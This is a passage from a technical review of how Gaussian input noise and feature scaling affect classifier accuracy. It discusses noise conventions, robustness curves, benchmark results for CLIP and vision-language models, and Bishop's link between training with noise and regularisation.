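| σ is 10% of the range | All | 10% | 0.35 |
| σ is 10% of the spread (Levene and Harris, with p = 1) | All | 2.9% | 0.10 |
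| Gaussian noise in 10% of values (SCI2S) | 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Scaled Gaussian noise, level 0.1 (RDocumentation) | 1 in 10 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Random replacement of 10% of values (KEEL) | 1 in 10 | 41% | 0.45 |

The largest overall error is about 20 times the smallest. Two schemes with the same overall error can still affect accuracy differently. If a classifier uses one feature and Gaussian noise is added to one value in ten, at most about 5% of predictions can flip, however large σ is, because half of the errors push the value away from the boundary. With a hundred equally important features, about ten are noisy in every input, and their errors add up in the score much as weaker noise in all hundred would.

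In the benchmarks in *Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge*, Teague (2022) found that when he altered fewer values, it took much stronger Gaussian noise to reduce his models' performance significantly.

The convention for images is simpler. Pixels scaled to [0, 1] have a fixed range, so σ = 0.1 is 10% of full brightness regardless of outliers. The SNR still varies from picture to picture. This noise is 0.4 times the pixel spread in a high-contrast photograph with a spread of 0.25, but twice the spread in a foggy one with a spread of 0.05. If σ is instead scaled by each pixel's own spread across the dataset, as the formula of Levene and Harris prescribes, a corner pixel that is black in every MNIST image receives no noise because its spread is zero.

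No single factor converts a result from one unit to another. A table with 30 features has 30 values of R/s, so one noise level in range units corresponds to 30 different levels in spread units. Which features get the most noise also matters because, according to SCI2S, noise does more harm in features that correlate strongly with the class.

### Why "up to 10%" is ambiguous

Ibias and colleagues describe their noise as Gaussian, with a strength of "up to 10% of the data range", and elsewhere assume that its amplitude is at most 10%. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the 10% can't be a strict limit. If it is the standard deviation, about a third of the errors are larger than 10% of the range. If it is a practical limit at three standard deviations, σ is about 3.3% of the range. It could also be the highest of several noise levels, since they plot how far their bin cut-points move at different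 noise strengths.

A value 20% of the range away from a threshold crosses it 2.3% of the time if σ is 10% of the range, but only once in a billion times if σ is 3.3%. Sáez lists a bounded noise model that draws errors uniformly between −E and E. With E at 10% of the range, this noise would never move the value across the threshold.

So any comparison of the binning results of Ibias and colleagues with other work carries an uncertainty of at least a factor of three in σ.

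### Min-max scaling and standardisation

The two most common ways to rescale a feature are min-max scaling, x′ = (x − min)/R, and standardisation, x′ = (x − mean)/s. Both have the form x′ = ax + c, where a and c are constants. If x already contains an error ε, the scaled value is

a(x + ε) + c = (ax + c) + aε.

Scaling multiplies a feature's spread and its noise level by the same factor, so it removes no noise and leaves the feature's SNR unchanged. For example, if incomes have a spread of 20,000 euros and people misreport them with an error of 2,000 euros, the noise is 10% of the spread both before and after scaling.

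Scaling can still change which features the trained network relies on. The network could undo the scaling by dividing its first-layer weights by a, but some weights are harder to reach through training than others. Training usually starts from random weights of similar size, so a feature whose values cover only a small part of the scale has little influence at first. Its weights also change slowly, because each adjustment is proportional to the size of the input.

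Many developers also add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to discourage large ones. After min-max scaling, the income column has a spread of 0.02 and an evenly distributed feature has a spread of 0.29. Income therefore needs about 14 times the weight for a change of one spread to move the score as much as it does for the other feature, and the penalty on that weight is about 200 times as large. This makes the network rely less on income, which reduces the harm from noise in that column but also wastes some of its information. Standardisation removes the imbalance by giving both features a spread of 1.

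The choice matters more if a researcher adds noise after scaling. On min-max-scaled data, σ = 0.1 is 10% of each feature's range, which is 35% of the spread for the evenly distributed feature and five times the spread for income. On standardised data, σ = 0.1 is 10% of the spread for both features. Teague describes two ways to get the second result. A researcher can standardise first and add the same noise to every feature, or leave each feature unscaled and adjust σ to its distribution in the training data. The two methods are mathematically identical if the second makes σ proportional to the spread and both calculate the spread from the same data.

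The order also makes no difference with min-max scaling if σ is set as a fraction of the range and the minimum and maximum come from the clean training data. If they come from noisy data, extreme noise values widen the range, and the clean signal occupies a smaller part of the scale.

### Robust scaling, clipping and quantile transforms

Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It also has the form ax + c, so it leaves the SNR unchanged, but an outlier hardly affects the median or the interquartile range. If the ordinary incomes are roughly normally distributed, their interquartile range is about 23,600 euros. Noise of 10% of that range is about 2,360 euros, with or without the millionaire in the table.

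That makes the interquartile range a steadier unit for noise than the full range, but it isn't evidence that robust scaling preserves accuracy under noise. Robust scaling also fails on features that mostly take one value. If 80% of customers have never missed a payment, the 25th and 75th percentiles of missed payments are both zero, so the interquartile range is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

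A developer can also clip a feature before scaling it, so that outliers don't set the range. If the noise is 10% of the range, clipping the incomes at their 99th percentile, about 81,000 euros, would reduce it from 100,000 euros to about 8,100. But clipping also gives all incomes above the limit the same value, so the network can't use the differences between them.

Researchers clip noisy tables as well as noisy images. Prakash R and colleagues return out-of-range values to the feature's original minimum or maximum, and their plots therefore show less noise at the ends of the range. As with black pixels, clipping can introduce a bias. Noise with σ = 100,000 would push an income of 40,000 euros below zero 34% of the time, and clipping at zero would then raise its average by about 23,000 euros. Teague's alternative for min-max-scaled features adjusts the noise to each value so that the result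 stays between 0 and 1, then shifts the noise to bring its mean closer to zero.

A quantile transform replaces each value with the share of training values below it. The median income becomes 0.5, and the 1,000,000 is placed right next to the second-highest income. The transform stretches the scale where values are dense and compresses it where they are sparse, and the noise is stretched or compressed with it. For a normally distributed feature, noise of 10% of the spread becomes 14% of the new spread near the median, but only about 2% at two spreads above the median.

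The transform gives limited protection against noise because it keeps values in order. If noise moves a value across a threshold, the transformed value also crosses the transformed threshold, so the flip probability doesn't change for a classifier that applies a single threshold to one feature. The transform can help when a network adds up many features, because errors in an extreme value no longer dominate the sum.

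Noise added after a quantile transform has an uneven effect in the original units. A shift of 0.1 in the transformed value moves a median value by about 0.25 of the original spread, but it can move a value two spreads above the median 0.84 of a spread towards the median.

Prakash R and colleagues provide some evidence on how much it matters to fit noise to the density of the data, though they did not test a quantile transform. They used records of credit card customers in Taiwan to predict who would default. In the "raw" version, they added noise scaled to 5% of each feature's spread to all its values. In the "adaptive" version, they sorted each feature into quantile bins and reduced the noise where neighbouring values lay close together. For each record, they measured the root mean square change in each model's output over 100 noisy copies, then averaged this over all records.

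For a neural network, the figure was 0.499 with raw noise and 0.149 with adaptive noise. XGBoost and a generalised linear model also appeared more than three times as stable with adaptive noise, although the nominal noise level was 5% throughout. Under both kinds of noise, the linear model was the most stable and XGBoost the least. In this experiment, the choice between raw and adaptive noise affected the measured stability much more than the choice of model did.

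### What a noise test must state

- The unit of σ, and the data behind it. For a share of the range, this includes whether the outliers were still in the data. If the noise affects only some values, the test must also give their share.
- Whether errors in different features are independent. Prakash R and colleagues normally give their noise the same correlations as the data. When they made it independent instead, the neural network's figure fell from 0.499 to 0.426, because errors in related features no longer moved together.
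- The point of insertion: before or after scaling, and in the training data, the test data or both.
- The clipping limits, if any, and whether clipping comes before or after the noise.
- Rounding. Both Levene and Harris and Prakash R and colleagues round noisy values of whole-number features, such as a count of late payments, back to whole numbers. An error below 0.5 then disappears. With σ = 0.1, only errors beyond five σ survive, so the feature is effectively noise-free. Prakash R and colleagues increased the noise for such features to get any changes at all.
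- The treatment of categorical features. RapidMiner cannot add noise to them, while the function in R Documentation replaces the chosen values at random. Prakash R and colleagues allow only combinations of categories that occur in the training data, and prefer swaps between categories with similar average outcomes. Their results show that this choice can change a comparison. With noise of 5% in the numerical features alone, the neural network and XGBoost were about equally stable, but the network was clearly less stable once the categories changed too, because it relied on them more.
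- The number of random draws, and how the test combines them. Suppose 142 test patients, a quarter of the breast cancer data, each have a 10% chance of a flip. The share of flipped predictions then varies between draws with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and averaging ten draws reduces this to 0.8. If a test reports the largest change instead of an average, the number of draws matters even more, because the expected maximum keeps rising as draws are added.

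## Measured loss of accuracy on tables, digits and photographs

Researchers usually measure how noise lowers a real network's accuracy by training the network on clean data, adding noise to the test inputs only, and counting the errors. They could calculate the loss instead if they knew the margin of every input. The measured results vary a great deal. Noise of 12% of the brightness range makes no visible difference to the accuracy of small networks that tell aeroplanes from cars, while noise of 8% is enough for CLIP, a widely used image model, to misclassify more than half of a set of small photographs.

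### An error bound for five data sets

Levene and Harris trained small networks on clean data and then raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where 1 means noise as large as the feature's own spread. They used breast cancer, heart disease and MNIST data (with 1,000 test images for MNIST), plus two regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. In one, it predicts the US cancer death rate from the calendar year, and in the other, it predicts flu vaccination rates from a single index number. Each regression task has only 31 data points.

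For the three classification tasks they measured the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The score for one input is

½ Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With two classes, a right answer given with 90% probability scores 0.01, a right answer given with 60% scores 0.16, and a wrong answer given with 90% scores 0.81. If the network were always completely certain, the average score would equal the share of wrong answers. Otherwise the two can move separately. When the probability of the right class slips from 90% to 86%, the score doubles although the predicted class stays the same. A doubled Brier score therefore doesn't mean twice as many misclassified patients.

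At each σ, Levene and Harris drew the noise repeatedly, calculated the average error over the test set for each draw, and looked for the smallest value θ that the error stays within at least 95% of the time:

ρ(σ) = min θ such that P(error ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95.

They then divided this upper bound by the clean error. Plotted against σ, the result is what they call a robustness curve. It starts at 1, and it reaches 2 where the bound is twice the clean error. To each curve they fitted the Gompertz function,

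f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))),

in which d is the level at the bottom, a the level at the top, c the noise level at which the curve is steepest, and b a measure of how abruptly it rises. The fits are close, with R² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) above 0.99 in every case. The knee is the point of sharpest bending before c, and Levene and Harris treat the stretch below it as the region where error grows slowly.

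The table gives the results with noise in all numerical features. The third column follows from the fitted curves.

| Data set | σ at which the bound is twice the clean error | Bound at σ = 1, as a multiple of the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths (regression) | 0.05 | 93 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination (regression) | 0.07 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
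| Heart disease | not reached | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

The last column is their overall ranking, in which 1 is the most robust. Cancer deaths rank first, although the error doubles sooner there than anywhere else, and heart disease ranks fourth, although its error never doubles. This happens because Levene and Harris rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes a and d and with them all information about how large the error becomes. The index then measures how late each curve rises. The second column is a better guide to how much noise a model can take.

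Dividing by the clean error also affects the comparison. On clean data, the heart disease network has a Brier score of 0.106, five times that of the breast cancer network (0.020), so its score must rise about five times as much to double. At σ = 1 the bounds are about 0.21 for heart disease and 0.11 for breast cancer. The absolute increases are about the same, and the breast cancer network under heavy noise does about as well as the heart disease network does on clean data. The bound for MNIST reaches 0.40, compared with 0.45 for a network that gives each digit a probability of 10%.

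Levene and Harris recommend the knee as the limit of tolerable noise for the three classification tasks. This limit seems too high for MNIST, whose knee is at σ = 0.19, where the bound is 2.8 times the clean error. For breast cancer the knee is at σ = 0, where the fitted curve gives 0.88 but the true value is 1 by definition. Even a fit with an R² of 0.999 can therefore be noticeably off at the low noise levels that matter most to a user.

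### Why some data sets suffer more

The heart disease network has an advantage because at most nine of its 28 inputs receive any noise. The other 19 encode categories, which Levene and Harris leave unchanged.

They also repeated the sweep with noise in only a fraction p of the values. On the breast cancer data, the error doubled at σ = 0.61 with p = 0.25, at 0.43 with p = 0.5, at 0.35 with p = 0.75 and at 0.30 with p = 1. Multiplying each σ by √p gives between 0.30 and 0.31, so strong noise in a few features raised the error as much as weaker noise in all of them with the same total variance. One would expect this if the network behaved like a linear classifier, because the variance of the noise in a linear score is proportional to pσ².

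The MNIST results don't follow this rule. The error doubled at σ = 0.46 when p = 0.25 and at σ = 0.15 when p = 1, which gives σ√p values of 0.23 and 0.15. Strong noise in a quarter of the pixels raised the error less than noise with the same total variance spread over the whole image.

Redundant features can protect a classifier from noise. Suppose nine features measure the same quantity with independent errors, and the classifier adds them up. Differences between patients become nine times as large as in one feature, but the errors become only three times as large because they partly cancel. Noise of 30% of the spread in each feature then has the same effect as noise of 10% in a single feature. In the margin formula, the extra features move the classes further apart without changing the noise perpendicular to the boundary. The protection disappears if training has put most of the weight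 on one feature or if all nine share the same error.

The breast cancer features overlap in this way, since the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus all describe its size. The two regression networks have a single input each, so the noise can't cancel across inputs, and their errors double at σ = 0.05 and 0.07. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Levene and Harris tested these two networks on the same 31 points they had trained them on. This makes the clean error look small, so it takes less noise to double it.

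There is less evidence for other kinds of model. Prakash R and colleagues compared a neural network with XGBoost and a linear model on credit-card records, but they measured how far the outputs moved, not how many predictions became wrong. Levene and Harris's method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it would work just as well for tree-based models, and they list testing these as a next step.

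### Accuracy on digits and on aeroplanes and cars

The MNIST result of Levene and Harris looks severe compared with other measurements on digits. At σ = 0.3, their fitted bound is a Brier score of nearly 0.1, about seven times the clean error. Here σ is a fraction of each pixel's spread, which can't exceed half the brightness range, so the noise is at most 0.15 of that range. Yet the ordinary network of Ford and colleagues was still 96.9% accurate with noise of 0.3 of the range. Differences between the networks and between the two error measures may explain part of this gap. The noise in Levene and Harris's experiment may also have been stronger than their formula prescribes.

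Kanwal, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector*, report high accuracy under even stronger noise. They converted the MNIST digits to pure black and white and used them with a small feedforward network, which reached 97.5% accuracy without noise. Accuracy settled above 95% with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, but with σ = 1.0 it dropped markedly and fluctuated from one pass through the training data to the next. However, they added the noise to the network's input layer during training, so the network apparently learned from noisy digits, which is easier than facing noise for the first time in a test.

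The result at σ = 0.5 still shows that the pixels in an image of a digit are redundant. If black is 0 and white is 1, noise of that size moves about one pixel in six across the midpoint, so that a black pixel becomes closer to white or a white pixel closer to black. The strokes of a digit are several pixels wide, so the network can still recognise their shape from the other pixels. At σ = 1.0, nearly one pixel in three crosses the midpoint.

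Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, compared networks trained with and without noise on distinguishing aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They raised σ from 0.004 to 1 times the brightness range, then clipped the pixels. They used three kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. One was a standard network, one had weights limited to +1 and −1, and the third had neurons that output only a sign and was trained by counting errors directly, without the smooth substitute that most training needs. For each kind, they trained 100 copies and took a majority vote.

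Noise up to σ = 0.125 did not change the accuracy of any of the three kinds of classifier, whether or not they were trained with noise. Above that level, accuracy fell for all three. The third kind's accuracy fell most steeply when trained on clean images, and stayed highest at high noise levels when trained with σ = 0.2.

Margins, the distances from images to the nearest misclassified points, explain why weak noise barely lowers the standard network's accuracy. Xue and colleagues used an attack to search for the nearest misclassified point around each of five test images, and found points at distances between 0.44 and 1.15. By the linear formula, noise with σ = 0.125 then flips at most 0.02% of the predictions, while σ = 0.5 flips between 1% and 19%, depending on the image. Adversarial attacks did far more damage, bringing the standard network's accuracy close to zero at a strength of 0.125.

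The formula fails for the network with sign neurons. The same attack found this network's errors about three times as far away on average, so the network should have tolerated more noise than the standard one, but its accuracy fell faster. The attack may have overestimated the distances, because it uses only the predicted class and Xue and colleagues limited it to 100 rounds to save time. Another possible explanation is that the boundary of such a network is far from flat. The thresholding MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested is a similar case.

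### Photographs

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four image classifiers on photographs degraded in several ways. Blur and noise lowered accuracy the most, and compression lowered it much less. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich made this kind of test into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies each corruption to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. For Gaussian noise, their published code sets σ to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 of the brightness range. CIFAR-10-C, the version for small pictures, uses much weaker noise, from 0.04 to 0.10, so severity 3 means a σ of 0.08 there and 0.18 in ImageNet-C.

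To compare networks, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up each network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early image network. The ratio depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness, because a network that makes fewer errors on clean photographs usually makes fewer on noisy ones too.

Much of the recent work uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on the data set in question, by comparing each picture with a written description of each class. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from severity 3, one level earlier than shot noise does, and that these two were the only corruptions that lowered accuracy consistently across different image models. It leaves out severity 5 because that level changes the photographs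 too drastically. In *Mint* (2025), a large CLIP model classified 27.4% of ImageNet-C's noisy photographs correctly, compared with an average of 39.6% over all corruptions. A smaller one reached 19.7% under noise on the hundred-class CIFAR-100-C, where its average was 35.8%.

Even weak noise can greatly reduce accuracy on small pictures. *Technical note on* (2026) reports that a small CLIP model classified 59.5% of CIFAR-10-C pictures correctly at σ = 0.06 and 45.8% at σ = 0.08. The small version of DINOv3, a Meta model trained on images without labels, scored 41.3% and 26.0%. Guessing would give 10%. The same DINOv3 model classified 76.9% of blurred pictures correctly at the same severity as the weaker noise, so the pictures' small size alone does not explain the errors. Part of the explanation may be that these models are designed for larger images. CLIP takes in 224 × 224 pixels, so a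 32 × 32 picture must first be enlarged sevenfold in width and height, which turns every noisy pixel into a blotch. Much of the noise's strength is then in the low frequencies, where it is harder to tell from the shapes in the picture.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another finding that may help explain such losses. CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers, and as corruption increases, these lists become more alike, both within a class and between classes. When the classes move closer together, the boundaries between them do too, and the margins shrink.

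### The effect of pretraining

Differences between models could come from their architecture or from what they learned. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) separates the two by keeping the architecture fixed. Every network in the table is the same vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The networks differ in their pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning. Each was then trained in the same way on a new classification task and tested on clean and noisy images.

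| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs, about 21,000 classes | 88.9% | 83.4% | 5.5 |
| Labelled photographs, 1,000 classes | 81.8% | 65.9% | 15.9 |
| Images with captions (DataComp) | 81.5% | 49.3% | 32.2 |
| Images with captions (MetaCLIP) | 78.7% | 43.6% | 35.1 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images | 74.4% | 35.6% | 38.8 |

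The second and third networks are almost equally accurate on clean images, but under noise they are more than 16 points apart. The order in the table suggests that training on many images isn't enough to keep accuracy high under noise, since the caption data sets are very large. The kind of training task seems to matter, though the networks' training also differed in other ways, such as how the images were altered during pretraining.

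The fixed average and spread used to standardise each colour channel during preprocessing have a smaller effect. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* compares OpenAI's constants with the usual ImageNet ones in a CLIP network given some additional training on labelled photographs. Noise lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 61.1% with OpenAI's constants and from 79.7% to 56.7% with ImageNet's. Rescaling doesn't change any pixel's signal-to-noise ratio, so the gap must come from how the network had learned to use its inputs or from chance variation in training, which was between one and two points here.

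The effect of noise also depends on the task. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's own report, gives the model the best ImageNet-C score of all those it compares, using a simple linear classifier trained on top. That score covers every type of corruption, so it does not rule out a weakness to Gaussian noise in the small version. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), Gaussian noise barely affected a large version trained to find manipulated regions in photographs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged areas that are really manipulated with the share of manipulated areas it finds, fell from 0.907 to 0.892 at the strongest noise setting.

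### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma. They gave the models 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test whose answers depend heavily on the image, and applied 49 types of corruption to the images. One type was Gaussian noise, with a σ of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 of the brightness range.

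At a noise level of 0.02, average accuracy was 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than without noise, a difference of one or two questions. Even at 0.10, Gaussian noise was not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models in the main comparison. Each model therefore lost no more accuracy to Gaussian noise than to its fifth most harmful corruption, which means at most 5.7 points for the largest Qwen model and at most 12.7 points for the most sensitive InternVL models.

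Shot noise better shows how these models cope with heavy noise. If Saxena and colleagues follow the usual formula, noise at the strongest setting has a standard deviation of 0.45 of the range in a white pixel and 0.22 in a pixel at a quarter of full brightness. The Qwen models lost 5.1 points on average and the Molmo models 5.6, while InternVL lost 12.4 and Gemma 12.9. Enlarging the image sixfold by interpolation, which people barely notice, lowered accuracy by about 30 points.

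These losses are much smaller than CLIP's on ImageNet-C, but the two tests are very different. Choosing among a few options is easier than picking one of a thousand classes. The nine models also answered about 41% of the questions correctly with no image, because the wording of a question often reveals the answer. With clean images they answered about 88% correctly, so only 47 points depend on seeing the picture. The strongest shot noise removed about 29% of Gemma's gain from the image and 11% of the Qwen models' gain.

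Saxena and colleagues also adapt the error ratio of Hendrycks and Dietterich, using Gemma instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Across all kinds of noise, the largest Qwen model made 56% as many errors as Gemma. It made 63% as many on clean images, so most of its lead under noise was already present without noise.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) plausibly attributes the overall resilience to the many imperfect pictures in large web collections used for training, although it finds that Gaussian noise still affects these models more than most other corruptions do. It also cautions against judging the models by their answers alone. Information in a model's internal representation of an image doesn't always reach the answer, and losing unused information to noise doesn't make the answer worse. Corruption therefore appeared to do the least harm at the stage of the written answer.

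### Confidence as accuracy falls

Evidence from vision-language models suggests that users often can't catch the errors noise causes by setting aside the answers a network is unsure of. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions with clean images, and again with 19 types of corruption at five severities, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option.

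Accuracy fell from 52% to 45% on average. Of the answers that were right on the clean images, 23% became wrong, while 10% of the wrong answers became right. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on clean images, also lost the most accuracy, falling 11.5 points from 66.7%. Falcon2 started at 44.1% and lost only 4 points.

To track confidence, Sui and colleagues calculate the gap between the probability of the chosen option and the ideal, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among the answers that turned from right to wrong, this gap grew by 0.679 on average. Let m₀ be the model's confidence in its right answer before the corruption, and m₁ its confidence in the wrong answer afterwards. The gap grows from 1 − m₀ to m₁, so

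m₁ + m₀ − 1 = 0.679.

Since m₀ can't be greater than 1, the average confidence in the new, wrong answers was at least 68%. If the models were equally confident before and after, the average was 84%. Among the answers that stayed right, confidence fell by 2 percentage points.

Several features of the test limit how far this result applies to Gaussian noise. The test pools all 19 corruptions, and blur did the most damage to answers that had been right. Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models changed their answers under corruption, so errors are more common in their set than in ordinary use. The probabilities come directly from the models' scores for the options, with no check that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Still, a filter that accepted every answer with a confidence above, say, 60% would probably have let through many of the errors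 that corruption caused.

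## Noise in the training data, the test data or both

Most of the networks in the previous section were trained only on clean data. Training on noisy inputs often reduces the accuracy lost to noise, because the network learns to rely less on features that noise easily obscures. It usually also lowers accuracy on clean data somewhat, and the protection can be weak against other kinds of noise. A classifier's accuracy therefore depends on whether noise is in the training data, the test data, both or neither. Ibias and colleagues test binning in these four cases, and a later section covers their results.

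### One example in all four cases

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements, A and B, to tell ill patients from healthy ones, and both groups are equally common. The class means differ by 0.2 on A, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class, and by 1 on B, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Within each class, A and B are independent and normally distributed. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on both, in the same units.

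On clean data, A is a much better feature than B because its class averages are ten spreads apart, while those of B are only 3.3 spreads apart. Adding noise with a spread of 0.2 makes B the better feature. Because variances add, the spread of A rises from 0.02 to √(0.02² + 0.2²) = 0.201, which leaves its class averages one spread apart. The spread of B rises only from 0.3 to 0.36, so its class averages are still 2.8 spreads apart.

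The best linear rule gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class:

- Clean training data: w_A = 0.2/0.0004 = 500 and w_B = 1/0.09 = 11.1.
- Noisy training data: w_A = 0.2/0.0404 = 4.95 and w_B = 1/0.13 = 7.69.

Only the ratio of the weights matters for the prediction, and it falls from 45 to 0.64. The rule puts its threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes, so its error rate is

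Φ(−D / 2S), with D = 0.2·w_A + 1·w_B and S = √(w_A²·v_A + w_B²·v_B).

D is the distance between the average scores, S is the spread of the score within a class, and v_A and v_B are the variances of the features in the test data. For a rule trained on clean data and tested on noisy data, D is 111.1 and S is 100.6, which gives Φ(−0.55), or 29%.

| Noise in | Weight of A relative to B | Share of inputs misclassified |
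|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45 | About 1 in 15 million |
| Training data only | 0.64 | 3.0% |
| Test data only | 45 | 29.0% |
| Both | 0.64 | 7.0% |

The rule trained on clean data gets 90% of the difference between its class scores from feature A, which the noise makes nearly useless. The rule trained on noisy data gets only 11% from A, so it does much better on noisy inputs but worse on clean ones, where A is the best feature available.

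The 7% error in the matched case is the lowest that any classifier, linear or not, can reach on these noisy inputs. The other 22 points of the 29% error come from the mismatch, and training on noisy data can remove them. In this example, doing so reduces errors overall only if more than about 12% of future inputs are noisy.

Matched training helps a linear rule only when the noise changes how reliable the features are relative to one another. If A and B had the same spread within each class, noise of equal strength would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave the predictions unchanged.

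### Why noise augmentation favours gentle slopes

Noise augmentation adds a fresh random draw of noise to each clean input every time the network trains on it, and leaves the label unchanged. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that weak noise of this kind has the same effect as a penalty on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its input. Tikhonov regularisation means adding such a penalty to the error that training minimises, to favour smooth functions.

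The derivation starts from a network with a single output y(x), a label t and the squared error ½(y − t)². For small noise ε, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the noisy input:

y(x + ε) ≈ y + Σᵢ εᵢ y′ᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ εᵢ εⱼ y″ᵢⱼ.

Here y′ᵢ is the slope of the output in the direction of feature i, and the second derivatives y″ᵢⱼ describe how the slopes change. The next step is to put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single εᵢ vanish because the noise has mean zero. Products of errors in two different features also average to zero, because the errors are uncorrelated, while εᵢ² averages σ². To order σ², what remains is

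average error ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (y′ᵢ)² + ½σ² (y − t) Σᵢ y″ᵢᵢ.

(Bishop's paper has an additional factor of ½ in the last term, which makes no difference to his result because that term drops out.)

The last term is awkward, since it can be negative and involves second derivatives. Bishop removes it by averaging over the labels that occur at the same x. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training brings y(x) to within about σ² of the average label at x. The average of y − t is then itself of order σ², which makes the whole term of order σ⁴, small enough to ignore. Training on noisy inputs is therefore equivalent to minimising

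½(y − t)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (y′ᵢ)²

on clean inputs, averaged over the data. The penalty is the squared slope of the output, and the noise variance sets its strength.

This explains the shift from feature A to feature B. A network that uses only A needs a slope of 5 to raise the output by 1 between the healthy and ill averages, because they are 0.2 apart, while a network that uses only B needs a slope of 1. The penalty is 25 times as large for A, so the trained network relies on A only if that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

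For a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty becomes ½σ²‖w‖², which is weight decay. The second derivatives are zero, so for squared error this result is exact at any noise level. Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000) explain in *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training* that, in a linear discriminant, noise adds the same amount to the variance of every feature. The four-case calculation uses this result.

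Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which is higher the less probability the network gives the right class, instead of squared error. Bishop derives a similar penalty for cross-entropy, with each squared slope divided by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. If the network computes y from a score a with the logistic function, the slope of y is y(1 − y) times the slope of a, and the penalty becomes ½σ² y(1 − y) Σᵢ (a′ᵢ)². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so the penalty is concentrated near the decision boundary, where a small input error is most likely to change the prediction.

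### Where the small-noise result stops applying

Bishop's result assumes weak, uncorrelated noise with mean zero, a large amount of data, and a network flexible enough to output the average label at each input. In practice, the noise is often not weak. In the four-case example, σ is as large as the gap between the classes on feature A, and image networks sometimes train with σ equal to half the brightness range.

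Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, describe what happens with noise of any size. Under squared error, a network that sees fresh noise on each pass learns the average label of all the training points that could have produced the noisy input, and each point counts in proportion to its probability of having done so. For Gaussian noise,

target(x̃) = Σₖ tₖ Pₖ, with Pₖ proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − xₖ‖² / 2σ²).

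Suppose a training set contains two patients, a healthy one with a value of 0 and an ill one with a value of 1. With noise of σ = 0.25, the target for a new value of 0.4 is a 17% probability of illness. With σ = 0.5 it is 40%, because noise that strong could easily have moved either patient's value to 0.4. The decision boundary stays at 0.5, but the probability of illness changes more gradually across it.

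With more points, the smoothing also removes small features of the boundary. A lone ill patient among many healthy ones gets a small region around her when σ is small, but loses it once σ is comparable to the distance to her neighbours. Losing the region helps if she is there by chance, but hurts if she represents a real subgroup.

*Noise Injection*, a theoretical paper on the same subject, compares the averaging to heat spreading through a material, which blurs sharp differences first. It uses this comparison to examine when the Taylor approximation is adequate.

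The other weak point in Bishop's argument is the amount of data it needs. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, Guozhong An (1996) derived the functions that training with noise minimises, and found that input noise adds penalty terms "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularisation. A difference can arise from the term with the second derivatives, which Bishop drops. He needs many labels at each input so that y − t averages to zero, but real training sets usually contain one label per input. If the network hasn't fitted that label, y − t isn't zero and the term stays in the sum.

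*Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) interprets An's work as showing that the regularisation claim is invalid. An's own summary is milder, since it also concludes that input noise encourages the output to be a smooth function of the input. In his simulations, input noise improved accuracy on new data in both a regression task and a classification task. Weight noise helped only with classification, and output noise had practically no effect.

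Developers can also combine noise with an explicit penalty. According to *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011), adding noise while training on a suitably chosen penalised error also penalises large second derivatives, which doesn't happen with an ordinary error. Training then discourages sharp bends in the network's output as well as steep slopes.

### Fresh noise and noise in the records

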